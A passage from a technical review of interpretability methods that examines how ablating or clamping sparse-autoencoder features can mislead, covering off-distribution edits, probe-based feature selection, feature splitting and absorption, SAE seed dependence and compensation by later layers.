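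Both edits succeed, but in case 1 the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero on every natural activation. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit worked through the network's usual mechanism. The average of the two natural A activations, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, scores zero. Both edits therefore depend on a value of $h_4$ that class A never has, even though case 2 uses a normal unit.

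A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score depends on both $u_3$ and a context value. After the edit in case 1, the network switches to C when the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas the threshold is at least 1.25 for the natural activations in the table. A test that used only context values of 0.75 or below would miss the problem.

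### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is an extra term in the training of DAS. For each edited activation $\hat{h}$, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of the variables. The average, $h_{\text{CL}}$, is called a counterfactual latent, and the extra term pulls the edit towards it:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

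In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without making the edits less accurate. On artificial data, training with a version of the term that covers only the relevant coordinates lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. Edits trained this way also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on new classes.

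The term reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. Experimenters also can't apply the term directly to a clamp, because the transcoder has already fixed the feature's direction and they choose only its value. The more useful lesson for clamps is to compare the result with real activations that have the intended property.

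### Dose-response curves and the observed range

A dose-response curve plots the effect of a clamp against its strength. The most informative part lies between ablation and the feature's normal value. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on the prompt and the log-odds of the correct answer are 3. In one model, the feature adds its activation to the log-odds. In another, the model doesn't use the feature, but a hidden unit subtracts $2\max(0, -a - 1)$ from the log-odds when the activation $a$ is below $-1$.

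| Multiplier | Activation | Log-odds if the feature is used | Log-odds if only the hidden unit responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −3 | −6 | −5 | −7 |

Clamping the feature at −3 makes both models give the wrong answer, so that result alone can't distinguish them. Lowering the clamp from 1 to 0 reduces the log-odds only in the model that uses the feature. As with the biology question, this difference wouldn't show up in a list of answers, because ablation leaves the right answer ahead in both models. The switch to synonyms at about four times the original activation is a partial dose-response result. Its consistency across languages suggests a shared mechanism, but we can't tell from the switching point alone whether smaller doses had any effect.

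Nadaf plotted such curves for one reward model by adding between −2 and 2 times a concept's direction to its activations. For agreement with the user, the score rose almost linearly, by 1.002 per unit. This is reassuring because small and large additions have about the same effect per unit, but it doesn't prove that the model naturally uses the direction. Adding a vector just before a linear output gives a straight line for any direction that overlaps with the output weights.

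Whether a clamp stays within a feature's observed range depends on the feature's activation on the prompt as well as the multiplier. If a feature has an activation of 2 on the prompt and reaches 10 elsewhere, multipliers from 0 to 5 keep it between its lowest and highest observed values. Any negative multiplier takes it outside that range, because transcoder features are never negative. An experimenter should report the clamped value alongside the feature's usual distribution. When several features are clamped together, each value can be ordinary even if the combination never occurs.

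### Using values from real inputs

Taking all the feature values from another prompt reduces that risk. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found the corresponding California features on a prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

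As with swapping grammatical number, general damage could explain a lost answer much more easily than a specific new one. The test would be stronger if both groups of features had exactly the values they take on the Oakland prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also tried replacements that were not US states. Some of these required larger strengths, which they suggest may be because such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

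Another control is to apply the same edit at a different token. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words such as "rabbit" are active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added a "green" feature, which changed the last word only when they did it at that line break. The size of the edit therefore can't explain the effect by itself, although later tokens may depend less on the other positions. In 25 other poems, adding a planned word at the line break made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

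### Distance from natural activations

An experimenter can also measure how unusual the whole edited activation is. Nadaf's software, which implements a check based on the work of Grant and colleagues, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(\tilde{x}) = \sqrt{(\tilde{x} - \mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\tilde{x} - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of activations on unedited inputs. Unlike ordinary distance, it takes correlations into account. Suppose two coordinates have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.8. The points $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$ are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because the coordinates rarely have opposite signs.

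With $d$ coordinates, the squared distance averages $d$ on the data used to fit it, so a typical distance is about 64 when $d = 4{,}096$. For a sparse feature, the distance should be compared more specifically with distances on other inputs where the feature is active. If a feature has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and nothing else varies along its direction, the standard deviation in that direction is only 0.1, so a natural activation of 10 is 100 standard deviations from the mean.

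A small distance can also be misleading. The midpoint between singular and plural subjects may lie exactly at the mean, at distance zero, even though no input produces it. Distance was also a poor way to detect the edits that used Liu and Chen's planted pathways.

Nadaf's software labels a distant edit "harmless" if its effect is small and "pernicious" if its effect is large. These labels help in deciding which edits to inspect, but an experimenter would also expect a large effect from clamping a feature that the model uses.

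Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct test. It fits a low-dimensional plane through the natural activations of the intended class that are nearest to the edited activation, then adds only the part of the edited activation that lies outside this plane to many natural activations. If this changes the output, the clamp's effect may come from the unnatural part of the edit. Otherwise, the divergence is probably harmless, at least in the contexts tested.

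## Features a probe reads and features the output depends on

The attribution graphs include features found by tracing an output back through the model. Tiwari and colleagues started from a probe instead, as amnesic probing does. They used an SAE to break the probe's direction into individual features, then ablated some of those features to see which ablations changed the model's answers.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

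Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was instructed to answer incorrectly, then asked to label factual statements true or false. The statements covered six topics, such as cities and inventors, in plain and negated forms. The probe was a single direction $w$ in the residual stream at layer 20, at the last token before the answer. An activation's position along $w$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

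The SAE at that layer has 16,384 features, and the probe's score is approximately a sum over them, apart from a constant:

$$w \cdot x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot v_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways:

1. **Alignment with the probe**, $|w \cdot v_i|$.
2. **Sensitivity of the output**, the average of $|\partial M / \partial f_i|$, where $M$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False".

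The two rankings had 2 of their top 16 features in common and 22 of their top 200, compared with 0.02 and 2.44 expected by chance. The overlap is therefore real, but most of the top features in each ranking are not among the top features in the other.

They then ablated three sets of equal size: features near the top of both rankings, features near the top of the probe's ranking only, and random features. An answer counts as flipped if $M$ changes sign. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Ablating 54 shared features flipped 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller.

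Ablating the 16 shared features flipped about twice as many answers as ablating the 16 features most aligned with the probe. The size of the edit can't explain this difference, because the shared features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, while the probe-aligned ones made up 13.9%.

A further comparison changes what the experiment shows about probes. Each set below has 16 features, and the figures are averages over five runs.

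| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Output most sensitive to them | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

To find the features in the first row, Tiwari and colleagues trained a sparse mask that accounts for each feature's activation as well as its alignment. Ablating feature $i$ changes the probe's score by $f_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$ and the output by roughly $f_i\,\partial M/\partial f_i$, but both original rankings leave out the activation $f_i$. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 1 contributes 0.5 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 20 contributes 2, although it ranks lower by alignment.

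The features that contribute most to the probe's score also affected the answers most. Their 17.6% is close to the 18.1% that Tiwari and colleagues got by projecting out the whole probe direction, a one-direction version of amnesic probing. So this probe did find something the model uses. The failure came from choosing features by the probe's weights without checking how active they are, and Tiwari and colleagues limit their conclusion to this way of choosing features.

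They also point out that nearly all the flips went in one direction, with 86 of 800 answers changing from "True" to "False" and 4 changing the other way. They take this as a sign that the shared features supply evidence for "True". But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation, so most flips would have gone that way anyway. The difference in rates is much smaller, since the ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Factual accuracy also fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation didn't make the model more honest.

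The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% when 96 shared features were ablated and fell to 10% when all 126 were, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. This complicates testing for redundancy by ablating many features together, as one might with the biology features. Ablating them together can have little effect even if the model uses every one, because their individual effects can cancel.

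### Controls that are as active as the chosen features

As in the SHIFT experiments, the random features here are a weak control because few of them are likely to be active on any given statement. Removing a random direction in BERT at least removes a little of the activation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses a better control. Each prompt in its task assigns a label to certain pairs of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might mean that the answer is "find". The prompt then lists several words, including one of the pairs, and Gemma-2-2B has to give the label. The words are arbitrary, so the model can only get the answer from the prompt. Ablating nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating similarly active features left it at 93.6%. Accuracy starts at 100% because the test keeps only examples the model gets right.

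The experimenters chose the nine features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all sets of labels. They did not consider the features' effect on the answer when choosing them. For the control, they drew 20 other sets of nine features with a similar activation frequency and average strength. Accuracy across these sets had a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

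This control is stricter than removing random directions because it removes features that were present in the activation about as often, and in about the same amount, as the chosen features. If removing any nine active features at the final token were enough to cause the damage, the controls would have caused similar damage.

However, the match is only approximate. The experimenters chose every feature that met their thresholds, so each control feature must have failed at least one of them. Matching the features individually also doesn't ensure that the total edits are the same size. Ablating two features with activations of 3 and 4 removes a vector of length 5 if their directions are at right angles, but one of length 7 if they point the same way.

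*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. Its control adds features in random order until their combined vector is about as long as the one the main ablation removes.

For single features, the equivalent control is another feature that is active at the same token and contributes a vector of the same length. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used such controls to test features whose weights promote a small group of related words, such as "trust" and "distrust". They ablated 100 of these features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the logit of the word that each feature promotes most. Depending on the layer, the tested feature had a larger effect than its control in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change in the logit was 0.8 to 7.1 for the tested features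 and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

Some of that difference follows from the design, because the residual stream carries a feature's vector forward to the output, and Liu and Deng measured the word that this vector raises most. The result shows that a feature's weights predict the effect of ablating it. It is weaker evidence about whether the model needs the feature for any particular task.

### A feature in the right place that is never active

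A feature can have exactly the right direction for a property and still be inactive whenever the property is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated this in a toy network that compresses 32 input numbers into 8 and then reconstructs them. The network represented 22 of the inputs well, each along a known direction. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations, matched each of the 22 inputs to the SAE feature closest to its direction, and ablated that feature while only that input was active. The measure of success was

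$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}.$$

If the target falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the ratio is 100. A ratio near 1 means the ablation affected the target about as much as the others on average.

In a well-trained SAE, the median ratio was 168.8. The denominator is an average over the 31 other outputs, so the side effects together would still come to about 18% of the effect on the target.

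In a deliberately poor SAE, the median was exactly zero. For 17 of the 22 inputs, the matched feature was never active in 500 samples containing that input, so there was nothing to ablate. Most of these 17 features can't have passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true direction, because only about 11% of the inputs passed it in SAEs of this kind. Bal's summary nevertheless describes all 17, or 77%, as having passed. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a deterministic procedure, 18 of the 22 inputs passed in the poor SAE, and 3 of those 18 had a matched feature that was never active.

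The more surprising cases are in the well-trained SAE. For 2 of the 22 inputs, the matched feature never activated on that input, although the cosine similarity was above 0.999. The network had stored two inputs in opposite directions, $v$ and $-v$, and the SAE had learned one feature for both. The similarity score ignores the sign, so the feature matched both inputs. But SAE activations can't be negative, so the feature responded to the first input and stayed at zero for the second.

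Ablating the feature therefore had no effect on the second input's output. Forcing the feature to a negative value changed the output because it added $-v$ to the activation, and the target effect was 310 times the side effect. A negative clamp can thus change an answer when zero ablation does not, by inserting the property stored in the opposite direction. Nobody has tested whether this happened with the biology features.

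A ratio of zero can come from a weak effect or an inactive feature. Bal reports both the ratio and how often each feature is active, which distinguishes the two cases with almost no extra work.

Bal also tried the method on an SAE for GPT-2-small, with 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. Even with the required similarity lowered to 0.5, only 7 concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was never active. The median ratio was 1.63, far below the toy network's, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. Seven features are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

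### Whether another SAE gives the same result

The word-label experiment had different results with different SAEs. Ablating 14 features of a Matryoshka SAE lowered accuracy to 19.9%, about as much as ablating the nine features of the original SAE. Ablating 25 features of an SAE trained the older way, with a penalty on the activations, left accuracy at 76.5%. All three SAEs had about 65,000 features and were applied to the same layer of the same model.

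Cho and colleagues examined this dependence in 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAEs. They concentrated on single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular", because this makes it easier to find features for the same word in two SAEs and compare them. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating similarly active controls did. The total counts a model's layer separately for each SAE family.

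The effects were often tiny. In Gemma-2-2B with the GemmaScope SAEs, ablating a feature typically lowered the word's logit by 0.0024, which reduces its odds by about 0.2%. The ablations clearly affected the model, but the phrase "causally necessary" in the paper's title suggests a much stronger effect.

With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within twice its earlier rank 96–98% of the time. With GemmaScope, it did so 62–71% of the time on the two Gemma-2 models. Cho and colleagues call this recovery, but they measured the rank at the layer they edited, by applying the model's output weights directly to the edited activation. The word had therefore mostly kept its rank without later layers having to restore it. They attribute this to other features at the same layer that also represent the word.

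The LlamaScope result is weaker evidence about SAE families than it appears, because Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size, so the model changed along with the SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, the word's final logit typically fell by 0.374, the largest fall in any of the seven combinations of model and SAE. That is hard to reconcile with the features being redundant, although logits from different models aren't directly comparable.

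Comparisons within one model are more convincing. In Gemma-3-1B, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with GemmaScope SAEs and in 18 of 25 with SAEs from another family, BatchTopK. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other. The two families agreed much more often on terms from code and mathematics than on function words.

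One cause of small ablation effects is the number of features active at once. Cho and colleagues compared four SAEs of the same width at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, which allowed 25, 50, 75 or 100 active features. Ablation lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.152, 0.094, 0.060 and 0.036, respectively. When more features help reconstruct an activation, each tends to contribute less, so ablating it has less effect. The model was the same throughout, so a small effect can reflect a setting of the SAE rather than a word that has little influence on the model.

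### Measuring two SAEs at the same token

Part of the disagreement between SAEs may come from where researchers measure the effect. They usually measure it at the token where a feature is most active, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, with one training choice changed in each, so that a given feature meant roughly the same thing in all six. In Gemma-2-2B, only 13.9% of the features were most active at the same token in two of these SAEs, compared with the 3.5% expected by chance.

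When Noël measured each SAE at its own preferred tokens, 7.6% of the variance in ablation effects came from differences between the SAEs on particular features. At shared tokens, no such differences were detectable. In Gemma-3-1B, switching to shared tokens reduced this share from 11.9% to 2.4%. Papers also often don't state whether they divide the effect by the size of the edit, a choice that can reverse the outcome of a comparison on the same data.

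Noël's criticism doesn't apply directly to Cho and colleagues, who averaged each feature's effect over all the tokens where it was active. But two SAEs' features for the same word can still be active at different tokens, which could explain some of the difference between families. Noël's six SAEs also had the same starting weights, which made them more alike than usual, so the result doesn't show that SAEs with different starting weights would agree when compared at the same token.

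### Repeating an ablation with a different random seed

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested SAEs that differ only in their random seed. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, rather than language models. Li paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other so that the directions agreed as closely as possible overall, ablated the two features separately, and compared the resulting changes in the output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

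$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}.$$

The sums run over many images. The ablation carried over if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, meaning the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

| Model and layer | Features in the SAE | Pairs whose ablations agreed | Features that agreed across all five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
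| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the pairs among trained features. The agreement was therefore far above what chance would produce, but the amount depended heavily on the setting.

Similar directions weren't enough. Li derived the error at the edited layer, before the rest of the model processes the change:

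$$\epsilon_{\text{layer}} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ measures how well the two features' activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $c = 0.98$, $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the error is 0.63, well above the limit. The two features point in almost the same direction but are active on different parts of the images. This error predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of the pairs.

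Even if the result doesn't carry over to another SAE, subtracting that vector did change the output in the way Li measured. But that change doesn't show that the model contains this feature and uses it, because another SAE trained in the same way on the same activations may have no feature with the same effect.

### Feature splitting

Larger SAEs may have had lower SCR scores because of splitting, in which several narrower features replace one general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even though the model may use the general category.

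Suppose removing the general property would lower some score by 3, and the three marks are equally common. Ablating the comma feature lowers the score by 3 at commas and has no effect elsewhere, so its average effect across the three marks is 1. An experimenter who ablated the features one at a time would find three minor features and miss the important property they share.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) look for feature splitting with probes limited to a few features. If allowing one more feature makes the probe much more accurate, the property is probably split across the features it uses. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, information about whether a word starts with L was split between a feature for lowercase "l" and one for capital "L". Ablating both together would be a fairer test of whether the model uses the first letter than ablating either alone.

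Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures in Li's experiment. When Li replaced the matched feature with a weighted combination of all the features in the second SAE, the number of successful pairs out of 2,560 rose only from 304 to 345 in one setting, from 1,057 to 1,104 in another and from 1,790 to 1,852 in a third.

### Feature absorption

In absorption, a general feature seems to represent a concept but is inactive on some examples of it, because more specific features represent the concept in those cases. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word was active instead.

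The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for "short", and suppose they are orthogonal unit vectors. The activation on "short" is $p + q$. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, which add up to 2. An SAE that merges them into one feature with direction $(p + q)/\sqrt{2}$ needs a single activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the merged version has the lower penalty.

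Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a small simulation. The SAE recovered each of four artificial properties when they occurred independently. When one property occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the two as described.

They then tested the effect on behaviour by prompting Gemma-2-2B to name the first letter of a word. The general S feature was inactive on "short", so ablating it there could not affect the answer. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's preference for S. After they removed the part of that feature along a probe's direction for "starts with S", ablating the remainder had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the S direction through a feature that anyone would have labelled as being about the word "short".

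The "short" feature also shows why alignment with a probe is a poor guide. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature was on other words. The two therefore contribute similar amounts along the probe's direction, but a ranking by alignment alone, like the first one Tiwari and colleagues tried, would place the "short" feature far below the general one.

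Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. Anyone who ablates a general feature should therefore check whether it is active on every input that has the property. LEACE avoids this problem because it doesn't use SAE features.

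### Compensation by later layers

Even if an ablation removes everything it should, the rest of the model may compensate and hide the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed the output of single attention layers while a model recalled facts. Later layers changed their outputs in response, and when the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of what the correct token's logit had lost. If such a layer had contributed 3 to the logit, removing it would lower the final logit by only about 0.9.

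At least three mechanisms can produce this pattern:

- **Backup components.** In the GPT-2 circuit that identifies who receives an object, ablating the attention heads that supply the person's name makes other heads start supplying it.
- **Weaker opposition.** The same circuit contains heads that normally lower the name's score, and their effect shrinks once there is less of it to oppose. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the compensation in several models to neurons in the last MLP that behave similarly.
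- **Normalisation.** Each layer rescales its input to a standard length. If an activation is $(3, 4)$, the next layer receives $(0.6, 0.8)$. After an ablation of the first coordinate it receives $(0, 1)$, so the second coordinate has more influence than before.

Whether the small final effect understates a component's importance depends on the mechanism. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit, and ablating it activates a backup that adds 2.1. The logit falls by only 0.9 even though the component was supplying the full 3, so the ablation understates its importance. Suppose instead that a later layer always cancels 70% of whatever the component adds. The component's net contribution in the intact model is then only 0.9, and the ablation measures it correctly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for this second view, in which much apparent self-repair is cancellation that was already happening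 in the intact model and stops when the component is removed.

Reducing the component gradually could help distinguish the two. With constant opposition, halving the component should lower the logit by 0.45, half the full effect. If a backup becomes active only when the component is nearly gone, halving it should lower the logit by 1.5, more than removing it completely would. *The Hydra Effect* found that compensation was roughly proportional to the loss. Constant opposition would produce that pattern, but so would a backup that grows with the loss.

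An experimenter can also repeat the ablation with the later layers fixed at their original outputs. The logit then falls by the full 3 in both cases, which shows that the later layers had compensated but not which kind of compensation occurred. These experiments removed attention layers and heads, whose outputs are usually much larger than the contribution of one SAE feature. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether ablating a feature triggers similar compensation. If it does, a used feature with a reliable backup would look unused in an ordinary ablation, however well the SAE had isolated it.
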